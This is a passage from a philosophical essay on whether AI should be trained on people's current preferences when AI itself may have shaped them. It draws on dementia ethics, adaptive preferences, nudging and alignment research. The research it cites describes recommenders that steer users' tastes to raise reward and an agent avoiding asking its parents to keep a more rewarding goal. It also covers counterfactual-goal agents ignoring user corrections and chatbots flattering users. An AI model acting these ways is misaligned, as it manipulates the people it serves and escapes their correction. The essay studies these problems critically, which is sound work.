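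Alice's earlier self would likewise be horrified by what her later self enjoys. Dworkin's distinction helps explain why this is troubling, since she valued her health, while the pleasure of fast food is an experience. But the same distinction counts against preserving most of the preferences that ratings record. Ben's old liking for plain paragraphs was an interest in a certain kind of reading experience, so if he no longer enjoys them, that old liking is not a reason to keep giving them to him.

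A more basic problem with the comparison is that Alice and Ben can still make their own decisions. Dworkin gave the earlier self authority only when the later self had lost the capacity for autonomy altogether, not when the later self merely had trouble with complex medical decisions. Other philosophers make it even harder to overrule the later self. Agnieszka Jaworska would let a patient's present interests prevail as long as the patient still values things, such as her family, even if she is too confused to act on those values. For Seana Shiffrin, it is enough that the patient can still make choices and exercise her will.

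Chatbot users who have come to like a friendlier style are well above all these thresholds, so even under Dworkin's argument their earlier preferences have no authority over their current ones. Dresser's argument about identity doesn't apply either, since nobody becomes a different person by getting used to a chatbot. If a patient with full capacity changes her mind about a treatment, her doctor follows the new decision.

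Alice's case is more worrying than dementia in one respect. Unlike a disease that makes patients content, a company may gain from a customer who has stopped worrying. This is a good reason to look into how her preference changed, but it doesn't show that she has lost the capacity to decide.

### Judging a chatbot before using one

Dresser's point about prediction applies well to preferences about AI. Many people who judged chatbots in 2022 had hardly used one, just as a healthy person who signs a dementia directive has never lived with dementia. In the experiments on emotional support, people who had wanted a human underestimated how supportive an AI would be. A developer that trained only on their first opinion would have preserved that mistake.

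Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers choices that change what we want. For instance, you may know that whether you marry or stay single, you will prefer the other. Bykvist concludes that whether a life is prudent for you does not depend on how you would have felt about it if you had never led it. If this is right, an outsider's low opinion of life with a chatbot is no reason to think such a life is bad for the person living it.

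Inexperienced raters can also be too generous, as people were at first with the warm chatbots in the month-long experiment. But people don't always judge better with experience, since they can mistake a chatbot's constant agreement for understanding. Neither group is the better judge of everything, and a developer who uses only ratings from inexperienced people can't find out where the two groups differ.

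Old ratings also don't cover questions that hadn't yet come up, such as how a coding agent should behave. A reward model trained on them will still score the agent's behaviour, because it produces a score for anything. If the old raters disliked chatbots that replied to a simple question with another question, the model might give a low score to an agent that asks before deleting someone's files. That score would look like the opinion of people in 2022, although nobody had asked them about agents deleting files.

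### The interests Gail outgrew

The forum post *AI models inherently alter "human values"* describes a hypothetical recommender that somehow learns Gail's exact interests before Gail first uses YouTube. Those interests are archery, ukulele covers of music from indie games, and craft projects. The recommender chooses videos to suit this list and never updates it.

Three months later, Gail has changed anyway. The archery videos have turned a casual interest into an obsession, and Gail has joined a local society and will compete in a tournament next month. The ukulele covers have started to annoy Gail, but the recommender keeps suggesting them. It may well also offer beginners' archery videos, which Gail no longer needs.

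Fixing the standard therefore didn't stop the influence. The recommender still affected Gail through the videos, and the fixed standard only prevented it from responding to the effect. The post concludes that such a recommender would be ineffective, and that every recommender, even one that picked videos at random, would change its users' interests. The second claim is too broad to be much use, since it puts Gail's archery in the same category as propaganda. But it is a fair warning against assuming that a system with a fixed standard doesn't change people.

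A defender of the earlier baseline could reply that the recommender recorded the wrong preference, because Gail originally wanted to watch enjoyable videos, and archery and ukulele covers were only what Gail enjoyed at the time. A recommender with this more general standard could drop the covers as soon as Gail tired of them. But it could also score higher by changing what Gail enjoys, for example by making Gail easier to please. If a standard refers to a person's future enjoyment, the system can still gain by influencing that person, even though the standard's wording is fixed.

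Ideally, the earlier standard would allow some changes and rule out others. Gail might be happy to outgrow ukulele covers but not to become a conspiracy theorist, and Alice might accept a new diet but not an assistant that talks her out of caring about her health. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't express such wishes directly, because its reward functions score what happens in the world and not the change from one standard to another. Ordinary ratings have the same limitation, because people choosing between two answers don't say how they would like their taste to develop.

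### Snapshots from an earlier century

The objection gets stronger over longer periods. In 1800, large numbers of people accepted slavery, and few thought that women should vote. If an AI system had been trained on their preferences, its advice to later generations would have supported those views long after they came under attack. Someone who proposes to keep training AI on the preferences of 2022 has to explain why that year is a better place to stop than 1800.

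The obvious reply is that we approve of the changes since 1800 because we are their result. Every generation tends to approve of its own values, and would do so even if they were worse. *What We Owe the Past* imagines descendants who care above all about making the world cute. They take a fund that an ancestor set aside to save rainforests and spend it on exterminating 99.99% of the world's species. They would presumably see the ancestor's concern for wildlife as a quaint mistake. According to the post, there has been real moral progress. But our approval of our own values doesn't prove it, since these descendants would approve of theirs too.

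Parfit makes a similar point about a single life. Someone should give more weight to their later values if they knew they would grow wiser, and to their earlier values if they knew they would grow less wise. Neither seems more likely in general. The same could be said of a society, in which case the date of a preference is a poor guide to its quality.

This reply weakens the historical objection without defeating it. We have better grounds for rejecting slavery than having come later, starting with what it did to enslaved people. Some people were already making these arguments in 1800, but a system that followed the majority's preferences from that year would have given the arguments no more weight as they won people over. An earlier baseline blocks changes for the better as well as for the worse, whether or not AI contributed to them. If Ben now writes friendlier emails because he changed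 jobs, or a parent wants different advice because they have had a second child, training on preferences from 2022 would discard those changes along with the ones that chatbots caused.

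## Training on the preferences people would have had without AI

If Ben starts to prefer friendlier emails because he changed jobs, training on the counterfactual baseline would keep his new taste. It would discard the taste only if chatbots had caused it. The baseline still changes as people change jobs, have children and are persuaded by arguments, and it leaves out only AI's part in those changes.

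Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate the idea with an AI system told to pursue whatever goal is in an envelope. If someone wrote the goal an hour ago, the system can't alter it, but nobody can update it either, which is the drawback of an earlier baseline. If the system must pursue the goal that will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can write an easy one and put it in. The third option is to have it pursue the goal that someone would have written by then if nobody had switched the system on. The system could still put its own note in the envelope, but it would gain nothing, because the note isn't evidence of what people would have written without the system.

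They also tried this in a small grid game. The agent plays a child who can become a banker or a doctor, and a parent's answer settles which goal is right. Reaching the banker's money earns 10 points if banking is the goal, reaching the doctor's stethoscope earns 1 point if medicine is, and each move loses 0.1. In one version, both parents would say "doctor". An ordinary learning agent avoids asking them, because their answer would leave it with the less rewarding goal, and goes straight for the money. The counterfactual agent follows the answer its mother would have given if it had asked her, so it picks up the stethoscope. Judged by the parents' answer, the ordinary agent ends up with −0.1 points and the counterfactual agent with 0.9.

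### Doing nothing as the yardstick

To apply the idea to people whose preferences change, Carroll and colleagues start from an *inaction policy*, under which the system does nothing at every step. The person's standard, θ, can still change under this policy, because their friends, their job and the advertising they see still affect them. The *natural reward evolution* is the probability distribution over the paths θ could then take. It is "natural" only in the sense that this particular system played no part in it. *Influence*, as before, is any departure from that evolution.

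One target built on these definitions is *natural-shifts reward*:

natural-shifts reward = sum over t of [ sum over θ of P(θₜ = θ | inaction) × R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ) ]

The formula scores what the system actually did by each standard the person might have held at step t if the system had done nothing. It weights each score by how likely the person would have been to hold that standard.

Natural-shifts reward fixes one fault of initial reward. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, initial reward favours showing him conspiracy theories for ever. But he would return to his natural state if the system did nothing, so natural-shifts reward gives 100 points for the first exposure and subtracts 100 for each one after that.

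Training on the preferences Derek would have had without the system doesn't help him, because he no longer has those preferences. He would have gone on dreaming of being a poet, so natural-shifts reward still favours talking him into poetry and doesn't count how much he hates it. The news site has a similar problem. Readers who had seen only sober headlines would have stayed trusting, and trusting readers enjoy clickbait. The policy that earns the most reward is therefore to show clickbait all the time, even though the real readers have become disillusioned.

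*Constrained real-time reward* avoids this by judging each step by the person's actual standard at that step, while ruling out any policy that influences them:

maximise the sum of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ), provided that P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | policy) = P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | inaction)

This rule would stop the AI from steering Derek toward poetry. But in most of the examples Carroll and colleagues examine, the best policy under the rule is to do nothing. A chatbot would also break the rule by teaching chess to someone who then comes to love the game.

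Kanwal and Tran propose a softer version, which limits how far people's preferences may move from what they would have been under a baseline policy. The developer measures the distance at each step and caps the total. If the developer can't observe preferences directly, it can compare what people choose in some fixed situation. This would leave room for chess, though someone has to decide how high the cap should be.

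Any version that relies on a counterfactual standard can also lead an AI to ignore complaints. Suppose an assistant deletes a file and its user tells it never to do that again. The user would never have given that instruction without the assistant. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns that an agent following a counterfactual standard may ignore a real update to its goal if the user would not have made that update under the safe policy used for comparison. A developer would have to make an exception for corrections, even though AI caused them.

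### Estimating the changes in a simulated recommender

To use these targets, a developer has to estimate how people would have changed without the system. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, made an early attempt with simulated users. They trained a model on records of what a recommender had offered and what users had picked. The model inferred how users' preferences were changing and could predict how they would change under a recommender that nobody had deployed.

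They also needed a stand-in for having no recommender. They would have liked to know how tastes would develop if people could see and take in everything on offer. Nobody can do that, so they used a recommender that picks items at random.

The researchers designed the simulation to reward manipulation. Users with certain tastes behaved more predictably and so were easier to please, and a recommender that planned ahead learned to push everyone towards one of those tastes. The researchers then trained a penalised version, which gave equal weight to users' current preferences, their initial preferences and the "natural" preferences they would have had under random recommendations. The table shows the value of users' choices by each standard.

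| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty worked, but it cost about 30% of the score by current preferences, which a company that lives on engagement would notice.

For these figures, the researchers used the simulated users' true psychology. When they used the learned model instead, it still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but it overestimated the unpenalised one's score. Measured by users' "natural" preferences, the unpenalised recommender trained this way had a true score of −1.83, while the model's estimate was +1.48. The researchers could detect the error only because they had written the simulated users themselves.

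With real people, researchers can't check their estimates against known true preferences. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses evidence from Netflix, where it is hard to tell whether viewing changes people's tastes or reflects them, an old problem in economics. If someone watches three thrillers in a row, the first may have given them a taste for thrillers, or they may have liked thrillers all along. The study models how recommendations affect what people watch, then simulates their choices from different catalogues. That is a step towards separating taste from influence, but predicting what today's viewers would pick from another catalogue is much easier than predicting what they would like after ten years without recommendations. The randomised experiments on warm and sycophantic chatbots measured changes in real people more directly, but they didn't include training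 a chatbot to avoid causing those changes.

### What an experiment can't measure

A developer can check a model of preference change by comparing its predictions with what users do next. But two models could predict users' behaviour equally well and still give different estimates of what those users would have wanted without AI. So few people remain unexposed to AI that nobody could tell which estimate was right, and a company could believe whichever model suited it.

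In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) study a method that scores a system's action as if people's preferences had developed the way they would have after some default action. They point out that, for effects lasting more than one step, experiments alone, even perfect ones, cannot identify the quantity the method needs.

Suppose a chatbot helps Ben get a new job. The higher salary should count in the chatbot's favour. But the job also gives him a taste for friendlier emails, and the method has to leave that out, because he would not have acquired it without the chatbot. The developer therefore needs to know how good Ben's new life is by the preferences he would have had without the chatbot. In a randomised trial, some people would get both the job and the new taste and others would get neither, so nobody would have the new job with the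 old taste. Farquhar and colleagues say that extra assumptions can make up for the missing data. Such assumptions are easy to make in a simulation but much harder to justify for people.

The example also shows how much the target excludes. Ben picked up his taste from his colleagues in the ordinary way, but it counts as influenced by AI because a chatbot improved his job application.

### Which world without AI?

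So far I have written as if there were only one world without AI.

There are many possible worlds without AI, and they give different training targets. In one, Ben types questions like the one about his boiler into a search engine, gets used to skimming tips, and comes to like bare lists. In another, he rings his sister, who always says how annoying it must be before she explains what to do, and he comes to like sympathy followed by plain sentences. If a developer showed both Bens the same chatbot answers, the first would choose an unsympathetic list and the second a sympathetic paragraph. Neither world has chatbots, so the developer can't decide which Ben to train on just by specifying "without AI".

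The grid game already had the same problem. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the counterfactual agent takes "banker" as the correct answer, but only because Armstrong and colleagues chose going to the mother as the default. If they had chosen going to the father, the agent would have taken "doctor" as correct.

Researchers who study social media have to make this choice too. Carroll and colleagues list several baselines these researchers have used: posts in reverse chronological order, a different recommender, random recommendations, and no platform at all. Random recommendations also change people, so they are not a neutral baseline. In a simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, users grew more interested in whatever they saw, so their preferences drifted even when the recommender chose at random.

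If one company's chatbot did not exist, its users would most likely use another company's chatbot instead. Suppose three companies offer equally warm chatbots, and using any of them raises the share of people who prefer warm answers from 50% to 60%. Without one of the companies, its customers would have used the other two chatbots, and 60% of them would still prefer warm answers. Each company could truthfully report that it had no influence by this measure, although together they had raised the share by 10 points. Comparing the present with a world without chatbots would reveal the shift, but developers know least about that world.

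### Propaganda, poverty and chance

Even if a developer could pick one world and describe it perfectly, the preferences in it might not be a good training target, because something other than AI could have manipulated them. Suppose that without the AI system, a propaganda channel would have had a 60% chance of turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist by now. Natural-shifts reward then scores each exposure to conspiracy theories at 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−100) = +20. By this measure, the system should show them to him, since the channel would probably have won him over anyway.

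Poverty can also shape the preferences people would have had without AI. A tenant who could never afford a lawyer may have stopped wanting to challenge unfair rent increases. If a chatbot explains her rights for free and she decides to fight the next increase, AI has influenced her new preference. A chatbot trained on the preferences she would have had without AI would therefore treat her as if she still didn't want to fight. Other preferences depend on luck, such as which music someone happened to hear at sixteen. It is hard to see why a preference formed by luck should count for more than one formed by a good explanation from a chatbot.

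One defence of this target is that it is cautious. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues argue that we don't know which preference changes are good, and that a system which stays close to changes we somewhat trust is unlikely to do anything terrible. They don't claim that natural changes are good, and they accept that their approach will penalise some harmless changes. This caution is sensible with a powerful new system, but it only justifies treating large departures from the counterfactual preferences as a warning, not treating those preferences as correct.

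Another defence is that a company should not help write the standard it uses to judge its own product. I find this more persuasive, but it supports less than it seems to.

AI's influence on people's preferences may be a reason not to train it on those preferences, but it doesn't show that the preferences people would have had without AI are a suitable replacement. Similarly, a judge who owns shares in a company should hand its case to someone else, but that person still has to be qualified to judge it.

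### Actions that every standard accepts

Carroll and colleagues also propose a more cautious rule, which doesn't require anyone to choose among a person's possible standards. They call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if, by every standard the person could come to hold, its expected total reward is at least as high as that of doing nothing:

expected sum of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ) under the policy ≥ expected sum under inaction, for every θ in Θ

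Several policies may pass this test. The full objective, *ParetoUD*, rules out a passing policy if another one does better by at least one standard and no worse by any other.

The rule does allow some influence. In one of the paper's examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor the future cook and Taylor the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both agree with the undecided Taylor that either is better than staying undecided. The system may therefore encourage Taylor towards either one.

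By contrast, only inaction passes by Bob's standards. If a policy shows him conspiracy theories k times on average, it scores −100k in total by his natural standard and +100k by his influenced one, while doing nothing scores 0 by both. His natural standard therefore rejects any policy with k above 0.

The rule would protect Bob's delusions just as firmly if he already believed the theories, even though its answer may seem right when he doesn't. The system might have good evidence against the theories, but it couldn't show him that evidence if his influenced standard scored it below 0, however grateful his natural self would be. The more extreme the states of mind a person could reach, the more vetoes there are.

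The rule also needs a definition of doing nothing. If Bob would otherwise use a rival's feed that shows him three conspiracy theories a day, a replacement is acceptable by his natural standard if it shows at most three, and by his influenced standard if it shows at least three. A new system could therefore replace the feed only by showing him exactly three.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may permit nothing, and suggest that this could be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system at all. The rule would often be too strict for tutors and therapy chatbots, which are meant to change people. But each of the seven other objectives they compare can lead to a policy that is worse than having no system by at least one of the person's own standards.

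### Withholding one feature at random

A developer can avoid many of these difficulties by asking only what people would want now if one feature had not reached them for the past two months. Suppose a company makes its chatbot warmer but leaves the old version in place for a randomly chosen 5% of users. After two months, it asks people in both groups to choose between the same pairs of answers. The company doesn't have to guess what people would choose without the feature, because it can ask people who never had it. Those people have the same search engines, friends and propaganda as everyone else, so the company also doesn't have to work out what they would want without those influences.

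If 60% of the new version's users chose the warmer answer, compared with 55% of the others, the reward model's formula would give warmth 0.41 points for the first group and 0.20 for the second. About half of the first group's measured preference for warmth would then come from using the new version for two months. With one choice per person, the company would need roughly 2,050 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of that size, and a popular chatbot has more than enough users for that.

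The test has to last long enough for habits to form, and a single conversation may be too short. Like any trial among people who already use chatbots, it does not measure the total influence of AI.

Within those limits, the company could decide before launch how large a gap would make it stop and investigate. It would learn from the comparison that the new version had caused the gap, but not which group's ratings to train on.

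## Whether discounting current preferences is paternalistic

Suppose the company trains its next chatbot only on ratings from the 5% of users who never had the warmer version. Those ratings favour warmth less, so most customers would get a less warm chatbot than they now say they want. If the company does this because it thinks so much warmth is bad for them, its decision looks paternalistic, meaning that it overrides or discounts what people want in order to benefit them.

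### The case for current preferences

Someone who thinks the company should train on what its customers want now could argue as follows:

1. The people who have the current preferences are the ones who will live with the outcome.
2. People may change their minds without asking anyone's permission.
3. No developer is entitled to decide which changes of mind count.
4. A developer that trains on anything other than current preferences is deciding which changes count.

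So developers should train on current preferences.

The first premise explains why Ben's present taste seems to matter more than his taste of three years ago, since only the present Ben will read the answers. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) gives two reasons for letting people judge whether a choice made them better off. Doing so respects them, and it may promote their welfare to the extent that they are uniquely placed to know what is good for them. The second reason is doubtful when a chatbot flatters its users, but the first still holds, because respect doesn't depend on people being right. However, the premise fits users much better than paid raters, because when a crowdworker compares two answers to a stranger's question, the stranger is the one who lives with the result.

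The second premise is hard to deny. Ben doesn't owe anyone an explanation of why he now likes sympathy, and "I got used to it" would be as good as most. But while this gives him a right not to be interfered with, it doesn't oblige a company to build his new taste into its next product, just as a baker whose customers have come to love very sweet bread may keep using the old recipe.

The last two premises also count against training on current preferences. If a company's own chatbot made Ben fonder of sympathy and the company trains on his ratings, it is deciding that this change counts. The company can't avoid the decision, though it may not notice making it. A defender of current preferences can still say that counting every change leaves the developer no discretion to abuse. That is a good reason to use current preferences by default, but it doesn't rule out exceptions.

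### Asking for something else

It isn't obvious that the cooler chatbot overrides anyone, because Ben can still get the warmth he wants by typing "be warmer" or changing a setting.

That makes the policy mild, but it can still be paternalistic. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend "nudges", such as reminders and default rules, which steer people towards what is good for them but leave them free to choose otherwise. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) accepts that this is a form of paternalism. He compares it to a GPS device, which lets the driver choose the destination but suggests a route meant to be better than the driver's own.

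Pettigrew's *Nudging for changing selves* (2022) distinguishes *means paternalism*, which helps people reach ends they already have, from *ends paternalism*, which steers them towards ends that someone else considers better. Making a chatbot less warm could be either. If Ben wants sound advice and the warmth makes him less critical of bad advice, the company is helping him get what he wants. If the company just thinks that people shouldn't enjoy sympathy from a machine, it is replacing his ends with its own.

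The company's reason might also have nothing to do with Ben's good. It may just not want to help set the standard by which it judges its own product. In that case the company isn't being paternalistic, even though users get exactly the same chatbot.

Being able to ask for something else matters less than it seems, because people tend to stay with what they are given. Sunstein describes a man called George who gets cheap electricity from coal and doesn't bother to switch to wind power. When the government makes slightly more expensive wind power the default, he doesn't bother to switch back. A chatbot's usual manner is also a default, so the training target will determine what many people get even if they could all ask for something different.

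Asking for flattery also can't restore everything. If Ben tells a chatbot to praise his poems, he will know why it praises them. Before, he enjoyed praise that he thought was sincere, and he loses that when a developer stops rewarding flattery. But he only had it because he misunderstood what the chatbot was doing, so he has little to complain about. People who know that it is flattery and like it anyway can still ask for it.

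### One user's request and a model for millions

If Alice's assistant orders the fast food she asks for, it respects what Carroll and colleagues call the autonomy of "current Alice". If she then gives it a thumbs-up and the developer leaves that rating out of the training data, she still gets the food she asked for. It's much less clear that her autonomy over what she eats extends to how the next model will talk to millions of other people.

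A rating is therefore more like a vote than a request. Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose the warmer answer. The next model may then be warm to everyone, including people who agree with the other 40. The autonomy of the 60 doesn't justify giving those people a warm chatbot. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that developers usually pool preferences in this way even though people's values are diverse and contested.

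If a company ignored most of its users' ratings, the users would have less say over a chatbot they all rely on, and they might reasonably resent that even if the chatbot did everything they asked. They would be objecting to who controls the chatbot, not to paternalism, and that may be the more serious objection.

Personalised training, like that in the PRISM-X experiment, blurs the distinction between ratings and requests. If a user's ratings affect only their own chatbot, the ratings work like a standing request, and a company that ignores them for the user's own good is plainly being paternalistic. But this kind of training also creates the shortest possible feedback loop, because the chatbot learns from the same person it influences.

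### The fox and the grapes

Philosophers and economists were arguing about whether to discount some preferences long before chatbots existed. In Aesop's fable, a fox can't reach some ripe grapes and decides they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster made this the standard example of an *adaptive preference*, one that a person has unconsciously adjusted to the options they believe are available.

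In Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), the fox is a problem for utilitarians who judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that measure, nobody loses if the fox goes without grapes, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he was convinced he would have to go without them, so it is hard to use his opinion to justify leaving him without them.

Elster's concept describes only how the preference came about. It contains no standard of how well off the person is, as LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains. The economist Amartya Sen was more concerned with how well off people are. People who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to want very little, so their contentment is a bad measure of how their lives are going.

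Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, concludes that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She proposes a list of central capabilities for everyone, and admits that many women have not wanted some of them for themselves. To limit the paternalism, she and Sen aim to make people able to do these things and let them choose whether to. For example, a woman should be able to stand for office whether or not she wants to.

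Khader, in *Adaptive preferences*, warns that outsiders looking for adaptive preferences are especially likely to discount what deprived people say about their own lives if they define such preferences as failures of autonomy. Bruckner (2009), in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing. Someone who realises that they will never be a concert pianist and comes to love teaching the piano hasn't obviously made a mistake. Bruckner would use the person's own appraisal to separate good adaptive preferences from bad ones.

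Elster's main point also applies to AI. A company that has spent two years getting people used to warm chatbots can't justify the warmth just by pointing out that people now like it. It would need some other reason, such as evidence that warm chatbots help people.

Ben is quite unlike the fox in other ways. The fox stopped wanting something he couldn't have, while Ben came to want something that a chatbot gave him. Ben can still get plain answers if he prefers them. Nobody excluded him from anything and then used his indifference to justify it.

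Some uses of AI are closer to the fable. A bank might replace its telephone staff with a chatbot, then find in a survey a year later that customers no longer care about talking to a person. A lonely man who thinks nobody would listen to him might decide that people are bad listeners anyway. Shi and colleagues' experiments suggest that some preferences for AI rest on too low an opinion of strangers, but they don't suggest that participants formed that opinion because they had no one to talk to.

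Nussbaum's remedy suits these cases because the bank could keep some telephone staff and let customers choose, which would address the worry without telling anyone what to want. Bruckner's defence supports Ben's taste for sympathetic answers. If Ben thinks about how he acquired it and is happy with the result, it seems no worse than a taste for the food he grew up with. However, Bruckner's test works only if the influence hasn't already changed how the person judges the result, so it can't vindicate the preferences of Bob, once he is a conspiracy theorist, or of the contented Alice.

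### Better off, as judged by themselves

Thaler and Sunstein base their defence of nudges on a similar appraisal, saying that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". This standard is often easy to apply. Sunstein's examples include Luke, who forgets his heart medicine and is glad of his doctor's reminders, and Ted, who wants to give up smoking and does so after seeing gruesome pictures on cigarette packets.

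Alice's original request resembles Ted's case because she wanted help resisting a temptation she foresaw. Such requests may be common. When Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online, 70% said they had a self-control issue.

The test gives no clear answer when the nudge itself produces the preference. For example, Mary prefers whichever health plan is her default, whether it is a cheap one with limited cover or an expensive one with better cover. She approves either way, so the test can rule out plans she would dislike but can't show which of these two is better. Sunstein concludes that someone has to ask directly which plan would be better for her. Paul and Sunstein find the same problem in life-changing decisions, after which people might be happy whichever option they had chosen.

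Pettigrew describes a worse case, based on an objection he credits to Paul and Sunstein. A man prefers to remain childless, but the government nudges him into adopting. He bonds with the child and is glad he was nudged. The nudge passes the test, although he didn't want to be a parent and approves only because the nudge led to a change in his values. Bob would approve of the conspiracy theories in the same way.

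Requiring people's approval both before and after their preferences change would protect Bob and Alice, who would have objected in advance. But Pettigrew shows that this rule can still approve a change that leaves someone much worse off. Suppose a woman values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If she becomes a parent, she will value them at 12 and 8. She prefers parenthood at both times, yet a nudge towards it would replace a life she values at 120 with one she values at 12. An AI companion could likewise make someone care much less for life in general, even if they wanted the companion beforehand and would still choose it afterwards.

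Pettigrew's solution is to average the values that a person's present and future selves give to each life. If the present self gets three quarters of the weight, the woman's figures are:

parenthood = ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99

no children = ¾ × 120 + ¼ × 120 = 120

The nudge now fails, as it should. But the man who adopted valued parenthood at 8 beforehand and 128 afterwards, a weighted average of 38, and would always have valued a childless life at 12, so Pettigrew accepts the nudge in his case after all.

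Pettigrew proposes this as a way to judge nudges, but it would be a dangerous objective for training AI. Those weights favor parenthood whenever the man's later self values it above 24. A system could therefore justify almost any change if it could make people enthusiastic enough about it. Real-time reward had the same problem. Pettigrew lets people give no weight to a future self whose values they find morally abhorrent. That might protect Bob, but it would hardly protect Alice, whose later self has only relaxed.

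### Approval and regret in conversations with Claude

Real users sometimes approve of an influence that has misled them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, looked for conversations that could disempower people, which it defines as leading them to false beliefs, to value judgements that aren't really their own, or to actions that don't fit their values. It separated conversations that only had this potential, such as one in which Claude confirms a user's delusion, from those with signs that the harm had happened.

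The researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, whether the risk was to users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Where there were signs of actual harm, the share was still above average among users who had adopted false beliefs, but well below average among users who had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own.

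Users in the second group had often seen something go wrong. Some had sent an ex-partner a message that Claude wrote, then come back to say "it wasn't me". Most users who had adopted a conspiracy theory still believed it, so their approval came from the influenced self, as Bob's would. Later judgement may work best when events can show that the chatbot was wrong. But the method partly produces this contrast, because the researchers often identified harmful actions by the user's regret, and people who regret a conversation are likely to rate it badly.

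The study also examined each conversation separately, so someone who gave a thumbs-up on Monday and regretted the advice on Friday would usually count as satisfied. The researchers also did not know how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer.

Sharma and colleagues say that the high ratings could also reflect a lasting human desire to defer to others. They don't regard deference as harmful in itself, since people reasonably defer to doctors. Someone who is too busy to write a difficult message, and is happy with the one Claude wrote, may have lost nothing, and it would be paternalistic to ignore their thumbs-up for their own good.

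The researchers then tested whether a reward model also favours disempowering answers, as the users seemed to. They took 360 invented prompts designed to invite such answers, generated 32 answers to each, and picked the best using a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing from more answers didn't change the share of disempowering ones much, so the reward model neither reproduced the users' bias nor corrected it.

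Discounting may need to affect only a small part of the data. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations from December 2025, about one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

### What an informed person would want

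A developer could also try to train on *idealised preferences*, meaning what people would want if they were well informed and thought clearly. If Bob and Alice were well informed, Bob wouldn't believe the conspiracy theories, and Alice would know what her diet was doing to her and why her assistant had been so soothing.

Pettigrew interprets Thaler and Sunstein's test as whether the person would approve of the nudge afterwards if they had all the relevant evidence, unlimited time and ability to think, and no irrational habits of mind. Applying the test therefore requires deciding which habits are irrational. In his example, a worker pays £140 a month into a pension and could pay £200. She would get more out of the extra £60 in retirement, but she cares much less about her retired self than about her present one. An idealised version of her would pay £200 if caring less is irrational, but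 might stick with £140 if it isn't. Experts disagree about whether it is irrational.

The same question arises for Ben, because a developer has to decide whether enjoying sympathy from a machine is an error before it can say what a clear-thinking Ben would want. There may also be no fact about what he would want. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, Hausman (2022) argues that a "purified" version of people's preferences can't serve as the standard for correcting their choices, because behavioural economists have found that people don't have a stable ranking of their options.

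*Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* raises two further problems. Setting stricter conditions on which desires count encourages planners to override what people actually want, and highly idealised preferences can't guide a planner in practice. For a developer, the two problems make each other worse. The further the ideal is from anything people say, the harder it is for anyone to check, and the easier it is for the developer to read its own opinions into it.

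A more modest approach is to give real people some of the missing information and ask them again. Before Ben rates the two answers about his boiler, the developer could tell him that it trained the chatbot to sound sympathetic, and that people in a month-long trial found warm chatbots less engaging over time. His rating would still be a current preference, so nobody would have overruled him. The developer would still choose which facts to mention, but Ben and outside critics could see that choice and object to it. This won't help with Bob, who would presumably dismiss the facts as part of the conspiracy.

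### Who benefits from ignoring a preference

Whichever way developers answer these questions, they have something to gain.

A developer that counts every current preference can profit from the ones it created. A customer who has come to want a chatbot's companionship will probably use it more and may pay for it longer. The ordinary practice of training on what users like can lead to this without anyone intending it. Sharma and colleagues call the high ratings for potentially disempowering conversations a "troubling incentive structure".

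A developer that may choose which preferences to ignore could dismiss almost any inconvenient one as shaped by AI, since nearly everyone now encounters AI. Suppose a chatbot explains to its users how much of their data the company stores, and thousands of them decide they want it deleted. AI did shape this preference, since they wouldn't have formed it without the chatbot, but that is a bad reason to disregard it.

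Anthropic's study shows how much judgement such decisions involve. One of the company's own models, Claude Opus 4.5, decided whether conversations threatened users' authentic values. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels. In the test of the reward model, the AI grader sometimes treated identical advice differently because one answer added a phrase like "but you know best". The researchers published their prompts and classification rules so others could apply them to other companies' chatbots.

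A company's profit from preferences its AI has created is probably the harder of the two conflicts of interest to notice. It can arise without anyone deciding to change preferences, and the customers whose preferences have changed are the least likely to complain. But a company has to decide to discount a preference, so outsiders can ask it to state its rule in advance and give its evidence.

They can also ask whether the company gains from the decision. A company that gives less weight to warmth will probably lose some engagement, as the penalised recommender did in simulation, so it has little reason to exaggerate the problem. A company that ignores a wish for data to be deleted saves money and trouble, so someone outside the company should check its reasons. In either case, the company can give a preference less weight in training and still let people ask for what they want. Ben's taste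 for sympathy might count less in the next model, but he should still get a sympathetic answer about his boiler if he asks for one.

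## Telling legitimate preference change from manipulation

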